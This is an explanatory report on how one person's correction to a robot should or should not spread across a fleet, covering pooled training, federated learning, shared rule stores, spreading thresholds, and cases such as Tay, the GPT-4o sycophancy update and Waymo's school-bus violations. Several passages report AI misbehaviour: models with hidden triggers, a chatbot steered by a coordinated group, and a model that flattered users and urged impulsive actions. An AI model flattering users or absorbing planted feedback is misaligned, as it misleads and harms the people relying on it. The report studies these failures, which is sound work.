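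A system with written rules can also show why it acted. The robot that learned about ownership could report its rule about Casey's things and its estimate that the mug was Casey's. A network can generate an explanation, but the explanation is another output of the same weights, not a record of what happened. Models can sometimes give limited information about the conditions that trigger their behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues cite work in which models trained to respond to a hidden trigger agreed that their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the user's message, but a nurse would want to know which feature. Written memory has a weaker version of this problem, because a language model can quote a stored rule that did not influence its decision.

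These findings about trained weights all come from language models that produce text. *CarryOn* and the system built by Zhang and colleagues leave the robot's trained skills unchanged and store corrections separately. *In-Context Learning for Robots* notes that developers can also train corrections into a robot's weights, but we can't infer from the experiments on emojis and insecure code how far a ban on taking mugs would then affect the robot's other movements.

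A hospital can combine methods. Zhang and colleagues' design keeps a site's declared rules in a separate store that no learned suggestion can override, though they have built only part of it. The ward could keep the nurse's ban there and use a trained network only to recognise when rounds are taking place. If the robot then refused to clear the desk at midnight, an engineer could check whether the rule was wrong or the network had mistaken two night nurses for a ward round.

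## How does a correction to one robot reach the rest of a fleet?

When the nurse has taught robot 7 to leave the mugs alone, the hospital's other robots have not yet learned to do the same. The fleet's operator can pass the correction on as a recording added to the training data for one network that all the robots share, as a change to a network's weights, or as an explicit rule. Researchers who work with real fleets have mostly used recordings, and mostly to teach robots to fold shirts and stock shelves.

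### Pooling recordings from every robot

In this design, all the robots run the same policy, a network that turns camera images and usually an instruction into movements. A correction spreads in four steps:

1. A robot gets into difficulty, and a person takes over its controls.
2. The robot uploads a recording of the attempt, including what the person made it do.
3. A central computer mixes the recordings from all the robots and trains the policy on them.
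4. Every robot downloads the new policy, usually between two attempts.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked how a few remote operators should divide their time among many robots. Their method first helps robots that are stuck, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those likely to get stuck soon. In simulations with 100 robots, it achieved up to 8.8 times the "return on human effort" of the alternatives. This measure divides the reward the fleet earns by the time people spend helping it, adjusted for the numbers of people and robots. They also tried the method on four real robot arms that pushed blocks while two people helped over the internet.

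Sirius-Fleet, the system in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is meant to call a person before anything goes wrong. It predicts how the scene will develop and alerts a person if the prediction resembles situations that led to earlier takeovers or looks unlike anything in the robots' past recordings. On 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time on average. People had to watch constantly in the first of three rounds, because the system had no takeovers to learn from yet.

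Neither method is likely to alert anyone about the mug, because a robot that picks it up smoothly isn't stuck or uncertain, and a mug on a desk is a familiar sight. The correction therefore has to start with somebody objecting.

Three systems from 2026 use much larger networks that already have broad skills:

| System | Robots | Tasks | Result | Human takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP* (2026) | 10 | Restocking groceries, folding laundry, assembling boxes | 94%, 96% and 98% success | Yes |
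| Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying* | 16 | Four grocery tasks, making tea, juice and cocktails, packing shoes | Average score up from 0.76 to 0.95 | Yes |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) | Up to 96 | Five, including packaging phones | 93.3% to 99.2% success | Only in the initial training |

*SOP* provides the clearest evidence that pooling itself helps. On the grocery tasks, three hours of training led to 80.5% success with one robot and 92.5% with four. Four robots reached 80% in 72 minutes, while one robot needed 174. Recordings of the robots' own attempts also improved success far more than extra demonstrations did. A policy trained on half of the initial data improved from 57.1% to 80.0% after three hours of practice and takeovers, while another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised success only from 57.6% to 61.2%.

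In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the live fleet contributed less of the gain than the table suggests. Training on older recordings, including failures, had already raised the score from 0.76 to 0.88, and four hours of work by the fleet added the last 0.07. The system was fast, though. A recording typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. If the nurse's correction travelled this way, it could start to influence every robot in the hospital within minutes.

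*Learning from Fleet Experience* mostly does without takeovers. People first train the policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. When an attempt fails, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the most similar stretches. It then trains the policy more often on those stretches. A robot that fumbles a phone can learn from another robot that handled the same moment well, without anybody showing it the right movement. With 96 robots, this raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3% of 120 trials. The trials used two robots that had contributed no training data, so they are good evidence that a skill carries over to other robots.

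### Combining models instead of recordings

A hospital may not want to upload recordings of its patients. In federated learning, the recordings stay on the robots:

1. Each robot trains its own copy of a network on what has happened to it.
2. It sends the network's weights to a server, but not the recordings.
3. The server combines the weights from all the robots, usually by averaging them.
4. Each robot receives the combined network and continues training from there.

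Two studies applied this to social behaviour, using the same set of about 1,000 computer-generated scenes in which the robot Pepper shares a living room with people and animals. For each scene, crowd workers had rated how appropriate eight actions would be, such as vacuuming, carrying warm food or starting a conversation. The researchers divided the training scenes between two or ten simulated robots, which had to learn to predict the ratings.

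In *Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments*, Checker, Churamani and Gunes (2024) described each scene to the robots as a list of 29 numbers, such as the number of people present and the distance from Pepper to the nearest ones. They compared plain averaging with four more elaborate methods, and averaging did about as well as any of them. With ten robots, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.45 with averaging and 0.47 with the best alternative.

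In *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024) trained the robots on pictures of the scenes and split the network in two. The robots share the layers that extract visual features from a scene, but each keeps its own layers for judging whether an action is appropriate. This was mainly meant to save computing power and keep each household's preferences private. On an enlarged set of scenes, the split network did as well as plain averaging when there were two robots (a correlation of 0.55 for both) and slightly worse when there were ten (0.56 against 0.59). It used about 87% less processor time.

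Neither study shows how well federated learning handles homes with different norms. Every simulated robot learned from a share of the same crowd's ratings and took the same test. A robot that had perfectly learned an unusual rule from its own home would have scored lower for it.

Suppose ten wards in such a home rate whether a robot may take mugs, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Nine wards give a 5 and the nurse's ward gives a 1. The fleet then combines its networks by plain averaging. In a network with a single linear layer, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the predictions, so every robot receives a network that predicts (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6. The robot on the nurse's ward can train its copy back towards 1, but the next round of averaging raises the prediction again. In deeper networks the outcome is harder to predict, but averaging probably still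 pulls predictions towards the majority.

The split network avoids this because the judging layers stay on each robot, but this also means the nurse's correction doesn't spread. Robot 12 may get better at recognising mugs and still take them, even if it works at the same desk as robot 7. An operator could perhaps share the visual layers across all hospitals and the judging layers only among robots on one ward. Someone would still have to decide in advance which robots live under the same norms.

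### Copying the rule itself

An explicit rule can travel without any training. Suppose that the hospital keeps a shared knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that all its robots can read:

1. Robot 7 turns the nurse's rebuke into a record with separate entries for the action, the context, the subject, the issuer and the reason.
2. It adds the record to the knowledge base.
3. Robot 12 looks up the records that concern its location and its planned actions.
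4. It works out which objects and places around it the terms of the rule refer to.
5. It checks its plans against the rule.

This is one-shot instruction for the whole fleet, since one sentence from the nurse can change what twenty robots do. It also requires sending very little data, because a rule fits into a few lines of text, whereas *SOP* sends each robot about 780 megabytes with every new policy.

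The fourth step is the difficult one. The ownership system by Tan and colleagues stores rules separately from beliefs about who owns what. If robot 7 shares only the rule against taking Casey's things, robot 12 can't tell which mug is Casey's. It also needs the fact about ownership and a way to recognise the mug in front of it as the one robot 7 recorded as Casey's. Tomic and colleagues moved a learned behaviour from a simulated shop robot to a factory robot, but a person had to write down which objects and actions corresponded.

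Copying also spreads mistakes. If robot 7 wrongly concludes that nobody may touch anything that has an owner, all the robots receive that rule at once, and it looks as authoritative as a correct one. It therefore seems wise to store the nurse's words and the circumstances with the inferred rule, so that another robot or an engineer could notice that the rule goes far beyond what she said.

If robots add what they have learned from the knowledge base back to it, a rule can seem better supported than it is. Olson and Forbus's program leaves 0.1 of each statement's weight uncommitted, and when *n* independent statements agree, the uncommitted part shrinks to 0.1ⁿ. If robots 7, 12 and 15 each report the mug rule, the program would put the support for it at 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, even though the rule came from one nurse and robots 12 and 15 merely copied it from robot 7. The remedy is to record who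 issued the rule and count those people instead of the robots that report it.

The systems by Tan and colleagues, Olson and Forbus, and Ayub and Wagner all store norms in a form that an engineer could copy. But each study tested a single learner, so the results don't show whether a second robot would apply a copied rule in the right places.

### What the recordings leave out

A shared rule can carry its scope with it, provided that somebody has filled in the entries. Pooled recordings have to convey the scope some other way, and the systems described above record little that would help:

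| System | What the policy learns from | How a takeover appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | Situations and the operator's actions in them | As the action to imitate |
| Liu and colleagues | Situations, actions, rewards and whether a human was in control | Marked at each step, with the stretch before it labelled a failure |
| *SOP* | Images, instructions, joint positions and actions | As a corrected stretch of the attempt |
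| Wang and colleagues | Observations, instructions, actions and whether the attempt succeeded | Like any other stretch |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Images, instructions, joint positions, actions and whether the attempt succeeded | Not at all after the initial training |

None of these entries identifies who objected. The most informative is the mark that Liu and colleagues use, but it shows only that some human had control. Hoque and colleagues explicitly assume that all the human supervisors would act in the same way, so their model can't represent two nurses who disagree. The person at the controls may also be a remote operator who has never seen the ward. If a nurse shouts and the operator pulls the arm back, the recording contains the operator's movement but doesn't show that the objection came from someone with a nurse's authority.

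The recording also lacks the reason for the correction. A retreating arm looks much the same whether the mug was half full, belonged to Casey or stood beside open notes. If the nurse only speaks and nobody takes over, the recording doesn't even include a retreat and shows an ordinary attempt to clear a desk.

The recordings preserve some information about place, because the cameras film it. A network could in principle learn that mugs are off limits at a desk with a blue lamp. But if two wards look alike, the network can't tell their recordings apart. Suppose people on ward A stopped robots from taking mugs 30 times, while on ward B robots took 300 mugs and nobody minded. A policy that faithfully imitated the pooled recordings would take the mug in about 300 of 330 cases, or 91% of the time, on both wards. Ward A's ban would have little effect there, and ward B's robots would sometimes leave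 mugs behind for no reason that people on the ward could find. This problem comes from the data, so it would arise even if the network never extended a correction beyond its examples.

An engineer might be able to trace a recording to its origin, because *SOP* keeps an identifier for each attempt. If the hospital also logs which robot made each attempt and when, someone could look up the ward and ask the nurse. But the policy doesn't learn from the identifier, so it would help someone investigate a complaint without changing how the robot behaves beforehand.

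### How training can reverse a ban

Missing information is one danger, and another is that some of the methods that make these systems good at physical tasks could turn a prohibition into its opposite.

Wang and colleagues give a reward only if an attempt ends in success, and they treat stretches under human control like all the others. Suppose robot 7 reaches for Casey's mug, and an operator steers the arm away and finishes clearing the desk. Someone marks the attempt as a success because the desk is clear, so the training may reward the reach for the mug as well. This is reasonable for a robot learning to make tea, where a clumsy movement matters little if the tea turns out well. Liu and colleagues' labels suit the mug better, because the reach would be labeled as the start of a failure. However, their system uses the labels mainly to teach robots when to call for help. The fleet would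 probably learn to ask a person before taking a mug, which is a fairly mild error about the scope of the norm.

The search for similar successes in *Learning from Fleet Experience* could do more harm. Suppose the robot on ward A takes a mug, and the operator marks the attempt as a failure because the nurse objected. The system then looks for successful attempts that resemble the moments before the failure. It may well find robots on ward B reaching for mugs on a similar desk, and train the shared policy more heavily on those attempts. The whole fleet, including the robot on ward A, would then get better at taking mugs. Nobody has reported this happening, but it follows from the method if wards with different rules share one policy, a case the experiments did not include.

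A rare correction can also make up too little of the training data to have much effect. Wang and colleagues collected about 60 hours of recordings from the working fleet, and drew about half of each training batch from them and the rest from older data. If the nurse's correction lasted ten seconds and training sampled the recordings evenly, it would make up about 1 in 43,000 samples. *SOP* balances its training between tasks, so that grocery data doesn't displace laundry data, but it doesn't balance between sites. It also draws at least 20% of the samples for each task from the original demonstrations. If those demonstrations show people clearing mugs from desks, the robots will keep training on that after the ward has banned it.

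### Why skills travel better than norms

All these methods share an assumption that is reasonable for skills, and Hoque and colleagues state it most plainly. In their mathematical model, the robots in a fleet may start in different situations, but the same actions have the same effects, earn the same rewards and count as the same faults for every robot. A wet cup that slips out of robot 7's gripper will probably slip out of robot 12's as well. In the laundry task, *SOP*'s robots often missed the garment several times in a row, which is a mistake in any home, and takeovers quickly corrected this.

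For norms, the assumption means that every ward has the same rules. Some rules, such as not blocking a fire exit, may be nearly that general. But the nurse's colleagues upstairs may want the opposite of what she does, and no training method determines whether their robots should receive her correction.

The two kinds of lesson also call for opposite treatment of local differences. *SOP* suggests that several robots do better than one partly because their combined recordings keep the policy from adapting too closely to the quirks of one workstation. With a norm, what looks like a quirk may be what the robot needs to learn. Wang and colleagues suspect that human corrections are a poor basis for long tasks because people correct inconsistently. When people correct robots about manners, some of that inconsistency will arise because they live by different rules.

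An operator who still wants to pool recordings could at least give the policy a way to tell the wards apart. Most of these policies take a language instruction as input, so "clear the desk" could become "clear the desk on ward A". The policy might then learn to associate the arm's retreat with those words. The experiments with passwords and text models suggest that this can work fairly well, though some of the behaviour is likely to carry over to other wards. Wang and colleagues gave each of their long tasks a single short instruction, so their results don't show how well a robot policy would follow such a distinction.

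As with a single robot, keeping the ban outside the trained network would probably be safer. The fleet could pool its recordings to get better at gripping mugs, while a separate rule stopped the robots on ward A from taking mugs, whichever version of the policy they were running. Attempts that the rule stopped would still need a label in the recordings. Otherwise those attempts would enter the pool as failures to pick up a mug, and the robots on ward B would learn from them.

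## When should one user's correction spread to other robots?

Once a hospital can send the nurse's correction to all its robots, someone has to decide whether to send it. Developers of software assistants face the same question. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a user who rejects a proposed itinerary. The lesson may apply only to that session, to that user, to a group of users or to everyone. If the developer applies it too widely, one person's preference can spread to other people's assistants.

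A fleet operator could adopt one of three simple policies: keep every correction at the site where somebody gave it, spread every correction immediately, or hold each one until people at other sites confirm it.

### The best case for each policy

Keeping corrections local works well when violations are a nuisance rather than a danger and people notice them immediately. Staff upstairs who also dislike losing their mugs will say so the first time it happens, and those who don't mind won't have the nurse's rule imposed on them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI assistants use what they remember about a person, includes a case in which an assistant turned one user's style into general advice on how a group should work. The nurse may even want different things from different robots. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory for software agents, allows for users whose preferences stay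 the same over time but conflict between agents.

Spreading a correction immediately works best when a single violation could do lasting harm. Suppose a robot brings water to a patient who mustn't drink before surgery, and a nurse stops it before the patient drinks. If only that robot learns from the correction, each of the others may have to make the same mistake and be stopped by someone before it learns.

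*Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) describes IRON, a program that monitors simulated cars at a crossroads. After a single collision, IRON writes a norm that would have prevented it, such as "stop if a car on your left is heading right", and broadcasts it to every car. It then scores each norm on whether obeying it avoids collisions and whether breaking it causes them. In 100 simulations in which cars ignored the norms 30% of the time, IRON always reached a stable set of norms that prevented collisions among cars that obeyed. In one typical run, it tried 16 norms and kept four.

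Morales and colleagues also compared those four norms with traffic lights, which prevented collisions just as well. Cars took 42% longer than on an empty road under IRON's norms and 143% longer with the lights. A blanket restriction can therefore be as safe as a precise one but delay cars much more. IRON's task was easy in one respect, because all the cars shared one junction and a collision is bad for everyone. The experiment didn't test what would happen if cars at the next junction needed a different rule.

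Holding a correction back until other people confirm it is most useful when people often object for personal reasons. If the nurse was having a bad day, nobody elsewhere will repeat her objection, and the correction won't spread. The drawback is that each confirmation usually requires another violation, because a robot upstairs has to reach for a mug before anyone there can object.

### A threshold for spreading

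A short calculation shows when each policy is reasonable. Let q be the fraction of other sites where the norm holds, b the value of preventing a violation, and c the cost of a needless restriction. If the operator spreads the ban to a randomly chosen site, it gains b with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q. Spreading is worthwhile if

q × b > (1 − q) × c, which means q > c / (b + c)

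The operator doesn't know q, but it can describe its uncertainty with a Beta distribution. It starts with Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, because it assumes that most household rebukes are local. Each site that agrees with the ban adds 1 to the first number, and each site that disagrees adds 1 to the second. The nurse's rebuke turns Beta(1, 9) into Beta(2, 9), which has an average of 2/11. The operator needs only the average, because gains and losses rise in proportion to q.

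| Sites that object, including the first | Expected q | Spread if b = c (threshold 0.5)? | Spread if b = 20c (threshold 0.048)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0.18 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0.50 | No (a tie) | Yes |
| 9 | 0.53 | Yes | Yes |

This is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities on real wards. If a violation and a needless restriction are equally bad, the operator should wait for nine agreeing sites. If a violation is 20 times as bad, one rebuke is enough. The top row is odd because, with b = 20c, the robots should refrain even before anybody objects. In such cases the rebuke matters mainly because it draws attention to an action nobody had thought to forbid.

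The result also depends on the shape of the starting assumption. Beta(1, 9) gives only a 0.2% chance that a norm holds at more than half of the sites. Beta(0.1, 0.9) has the same average of 0.1, but under it most norms hold either almost nowhere or almost everywhere. After one rebuke, its average rises to 1.1/2 = 0.55, so the operator should spread the ban at once even if b = c. Beta(0.1, 0.9) may suit a mixture of purely personal wishes and rules like keeping fire exits clear, while Beta(1, 9) is better suited to customs that a minority of sites share.

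Text chat offers some evidence about how often one user's feedback applies to others. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted users' complaints and corrections from real conversations. Some were personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A language model judged that 47.9% of the pieces of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of 165 verdicts, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

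An operator could use a similar filter before spreading a correction. But the reviewer saw the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement, and nobody asked the other users. The share could also be much lower for rebukes on a ward, since an error in a chatbot's answer is often wrong for every reader.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The table counts each site as a separate piece of evidence. If nine wards object because one infection-control manager told them to, their objections count as one piece of evidence, and the expected q is still 2/11.

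It also counts only objections. Suppose people at nine sites object to robots taking mugs, while people at 40 other sites watch robots do it and say nothing. If their silence means they don't mind, the expected q is (1 + 9)/(10 + 9 + 40) = 0.17, slightly less than after the first rebuke. An operator that logs only rebukes would see nine sites in favour of the prohibition and none against it.

The harm from each kind of mistake is also hard to know, partly because the two kinds last for different lengths of time. Where the norm holds, somebody will probably object to the first violation, so spreading the ban prevents only one or two violations. Where it doesn't hold, the ban may last for months without a complaint. If one violation is as bad as 20 uncollected mugs, and a needless ban leaves 300 mugs uncollected before anybody notices, then b is 20, c is 300, and the threshold is 300/320, or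 0.94. An operator that compared one violation with one uncollected mug would have set the threshold at 0.048.

Finally, the calculation assumes that people mean what they say. Nine accounts may belong to one person, or to nine people who agreed to cause trouble.

### Who may decide for whom?

The formula treats the nurse's rebuke as evidence of what other people want, but some corrections are instructions that other people have to follow. If the head of infection control bans robots from touching used cups, the ban applies on every ward in the hospital, whatever the staff there would have preferred. It seems reasonable to apply a correction automatically wherever the person who gave it has authority, and to treat it only as evidence elsewhere. A visitor may have authority over her own coat, a nurse over her ward, and a hospital director over the whole building.

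This requires the robot to record what authority the person correcting it has. In the data format used by Sarathy and colleagues, each source can endorse a norm, reject it or leave it open, and carries a weight for its reliability or expertise. In their test, they weighted everyone equally. Better weights still wouldn't record who has authority. They could favour a visiting hygiene expert's view of the mugs over that of a new ward manager who knows little about hygiene, even if only the manager has the right to instruct the ward's robots.

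The robot also has to identify who is speaking. In a home trial described in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her a reminder meant for the mother. If a robot made the same mistake when receiving a correction, it might send a child's rule to other homes as if a parent had set it.

Differences between communities matter because q averages over them. Suppose that 20% of a fleet works on hospital wards, where a ban holds at 80% of sites, and the rest works in offices, where it holds at 5%. Across the fleet, q is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. If spreading a ban wrongly is as bad as wrongly keeping it local, the operator would keep this one local, although it ought to spread to the wards. A fleet-wide average serves minorities particularly badly. Few homes may have a rule about keeping meat and milk dishes apart, but a household that follows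 it would probably be glad if its new robot already knew it.

To send the rule only to such homes, however, the operator has to know or guess their religion. Corrections reveal a lot about the people who give them. "Don't vacuum before two" may mean that somebody works nights, and "Leave those bottles alone" may reveal an illness or a drinking problem. Sending the speaker's words along with each rule helps others check its scope, but it could also spread this private information. As a compromise, the operator could send only the action and the kind of place, and leave the person's words at the original site, where an engineer could ask permission to see them.

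Other users may also want to refuse a correction, but they can only do so if they know about it. Otherwise, people who rely on a robot to clear their desks could find that it has stopped and not know that a nurse in another building had objected. They should probably be able to reject a rule about mugs but not one that protects somebody else, such as the patient who mustn't drink. People who share a robot may also disagree about whether to refuse a correction. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes settling such conflicts by weighing each user's reasons alongside what the robot observes. For example, a user may say that she doesn't feel safe repeating an exercise, and the robot may have detected a risk of falling.

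The person who gave the correction may want to withdraw it too. *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that ChatGPT users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, even if they had learned something new. The design of the feedback buttons also effectively discouraged users from discussing their verdicts with each other. Corrections collected this way show what individuals thought at one moment, which is a poor substitute for a rule that a community has agreed on.

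### Why permissions need a higher threshold

Suppose the nurse says instead, "Go ahead, you can always take the mugs." If the operator spreads this permission, it gains c at each site where the permission holds, because robots there stop leaving mugs for no reason, and loses b at each site where it doesn't, because robots there start breaking a norm. If p is the fraction of sites where the permission holds, the operator should spread it when p exceeds b / (b + c).

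If a violation and a needless restriction are equally bad, the threshold for spreading the permission is 0.5, as it was for the ban. If a violation is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. Starting from Beta(1, 9), the operator would then need 180 agreeing sites to spread the permission, compared with one to spread the ban. Even if the operator started with every value of p equally likely, it would need 20 agreeing sites to spread the permission.

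Many permissions also cover only what belongs to the person who gives them. Casey can let robots take her mug, but she can't let them take Robin's. If a patient lets a robot use its camera in her room and the operator applies her permission to other rooms, the robots will film people who never agreed. A permission from another site should therefore never cancel a local ban.

On the other hand, people complain about a wrong permission sooner than about a wrong ban, so an operator might reasonably spread a permission about mugs to other robots and wait for objections. This doesn't work for cameras, since patients may not notice a robot filming.

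A wrong ban can be more dangerous than a wrong permission. If a household tells its robot to stay out of the bedroom and the ban spreads, a robot in another home may fail to check on someone who has fallen in the bedroom. For each action, the operator needs to estimate the harm from either mistake, and can't assume that refraining is always safe.

### When feedback changed a system for everyone

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for social media users aged 18 to 24. According to a company statement quoted by Neowin, Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and expected it to improve through contact with more people. The BBC's *Tay* reports that the chatbot quickly began denying the Holocaust and that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised on 25 March (Vanian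 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked, but that many people believed Tay had learned phrases that users asked it to repeat. If so, a few users changed what the chatbot said to others, but if Tay merely repeated the phrases on request, the incident is weaker evidence about learning. Either way, the tests before the release had missed what a coordinated group could do, and counting how many users agreed would not have protected against it.

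GPT-4o became noticeably more eager to please without any attack, after an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. Millions of people used the model through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

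In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Each rating applied to one answer to one user, but training used the ratings to shape the answers everyone received. A user who liked a compliment wasn't asking for the model to compliment everyone. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

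OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later acknowledged that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no chance to refuse it.

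These cases involved many users, but *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) indicates that a single user's feedback can alter a language model that everyone shares.

### Questions, warnings and conditions

An operator doesn't have to choose between keeping a correction local and imposing it everywhere. It can spread the correction as a question. When robot 12 first plans to take a mug from a desk, it asks whether people there mind. If the answer is reliable, asking costs only the interruption, and the operator can compare that with the expected loss under the other policies. After one rebuke, with q at 2/11:

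| Costs | Expected loss if the correction stays local | Expected loss if the ban spreads | Ask if an interruption costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, c = 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| b = 20, c = 1 | 3.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Asking is most useful when both mistakes would have serious consequences. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) give another reason to ask in *Extended Norms*: a norm isn't always a complete rule that a robot can store, so people and robots may have to negotiate on the spot what it requires. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental. In tests, individual robots have asked people about norms, including Pepper on the Penn State campus, but not in response to a correction given to another robot. In a fleet of 20, every correction could prompt up to 19 questions, so the operator would need to limit them.

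A warning requires less of people. Robot 12 could announce that it is about to clear the mugs, wait a few seconds and continue unless somebody objects. This seems untested as a way to spread corrections, and it fails when nobody is in the room.

The operator can also attach conditions, such as limiting the ban to ward desks with open notes. *Who Remembers What?* points out that a memory shared by all agents can still hold a lesson that applies to one user if the entry names that user. It also warns that pooling lessons can raise the success rate on tasks but lose information about how each user wants the work done. ShareMem, a design for software agents in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), stores task knowledge separately from user preferences. Agents share what they have learned about how to do tasks, but each looks up only the preferences of the user it serves. A ward's norm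 is neither a technique nor one person's preference, so it doesn't fit neatly into either store and would need a third that everyone on the ward shares.

Comparing users can also help determine where a correction should apply. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes that robots predict what someone will find appropriate from groups of people with similar priorities, such as safety or efficiency, much as a shop recommends products. A new ward could then receive corrections from wards whose earlier corrections matched its own. This would avoid applying one average to the whole fleet, but it is still a proposal, and it would require the operator to collect and protect data on people's habits and routines.

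IRON was more cautious about widening the conditions under which a norm applied. It replaced several narrow norms with a wider one only when every narrower case had an active norm and all of those norms had performed well. A hospital that copied this approach would ban robots from clearing any desk only after a separate ban had succeeded for each type of desk. This prevents careless generalisation, but it leaves a new type of desk unprotected until someone objects to a robot clearing it.

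### Staged release, expiry and reversal

In a staged release, the operator sends the correction to a few sites and checks the results before sending it to more. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update this way, but the trial failed because it measured whether users liked the model, not whether the model flattered them. The company later said it would sometimes add a phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, and would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when such trials look good. Volunteers may not be typical, so for a ban on taking mugs, the operator should choose the sites at random and ask people there about uncollected mugs, since few would complain unprompted.

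The ban could also expire after a month unless somebody at the site confirms it. IRON again comes closest to testing this. It withdrew a norm, or replaced it with narrower ones, if breaking it seldom led to a collision. It counted each harmful violation twice and each harmless one once. If one violation in ten caused a collision, the norm would score 2/(2 + 9) = 0.18, low enough for withdrawal if the score stayed there. The method depended on some cars breaking the norms, because obedience gave no evidence of whether a norm was necessary. Robots that obey the ban would likewise have to take a mug occasionally to find out whether anybody still minds. That is acceptable with mugs but not with a rule against giving a patient drinks, which a person should review instead.

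An operator can reverse an explicit rule by deleting it, provided that the operator kept a list of the robots that received the rule and none of them has merged it with other rules. With a trained network, reversal depends on how people gave their corrections. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated three users who took turns correcting one robot, then tried to remove everything that one of them had taught it. Because the users were programs, the researchers could rerun the process without that user and see what the robot should be like after a successful removal.

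When users took over the controls completely, one method of removing a user's influence worked. Pathak and Krishna went back to a copy of the network saved before that user's first session, then repeated everyone else's training sessions in their original order. The resulting robot was as close to the correct one as random variation in training allows. Deleting the user's data and retraining on all the rest together did not work, because the order of training mattered.

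When users only nudged the robot's movements, no method fully succeeded. If a user moves an action 30% of the way towards what she wants, the other 70% still comes from the robot's existing behaviour, which the removed user had helped to shape. The other users' corrections therefore preserved some of his habits. This problem would probably be worse in a fleet, because a correction that spreads affects what people at every site see and correct next.

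Other people's corrections may not fully remove a bad lesson. In one test by Pathak and Krishna, all the remaining users opposed a habit the robot had learned from a removed user. The habit shrank to 15% of its original strength but stayed there, because his old corrections were still in the training data. When Pathak and Krishna deleted those corrections too, it fell to 2%.

The successful method requires a log of who corrected the robot, when, and what the robot was doing. Such a log is sensitive in a home or a clinic, and it was only moderately useful for finding out whom to remove. Using it to find the one clearly harmful user among three worked in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had random preferences, using it to rank their influence on a behaviour worked no better than counting each user's corrections.

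## What has happened when rules were corrected across fleets of self-driving cars?

Operators of self-driving cars already make the kind of fleet-wide correction the hospital is considering. When one car breaks a traffic rule, the company can change the software in all its cars. These cases are unusually well documented because US manufacturers have to report safety defects to a regulator, which publishes the reports.

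A traffic violation is easier to act on than a nurse's "Don't do that!" A legislature has already decided whom the rule binds, so nobody has to work out whether "stop for school buses" covers one car or all of them. Most objections come from officials, who can cite a statute, a time and a place. Engineers, rather than the cars, interpret the objection, look for the cause and decide how widely to apply the fix. These cases therefore can't show whether a robot could infer a norm's scope from a rebuke, but they do show what can go wrong after people have agreed on the norm and sent a correction to every vehicle.

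### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. On 22 September 2025, one of them came out of a side street in Atlanta and came upon a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about this one incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's driverless system covered about two million miles a week. It was reasonable to generalise from one car to about 2,000 because they all ran the same driving system.

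The news from Atlanta also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a Waymo car, but the videos showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August, so the lack of reports did not mean the cars were behaving well.

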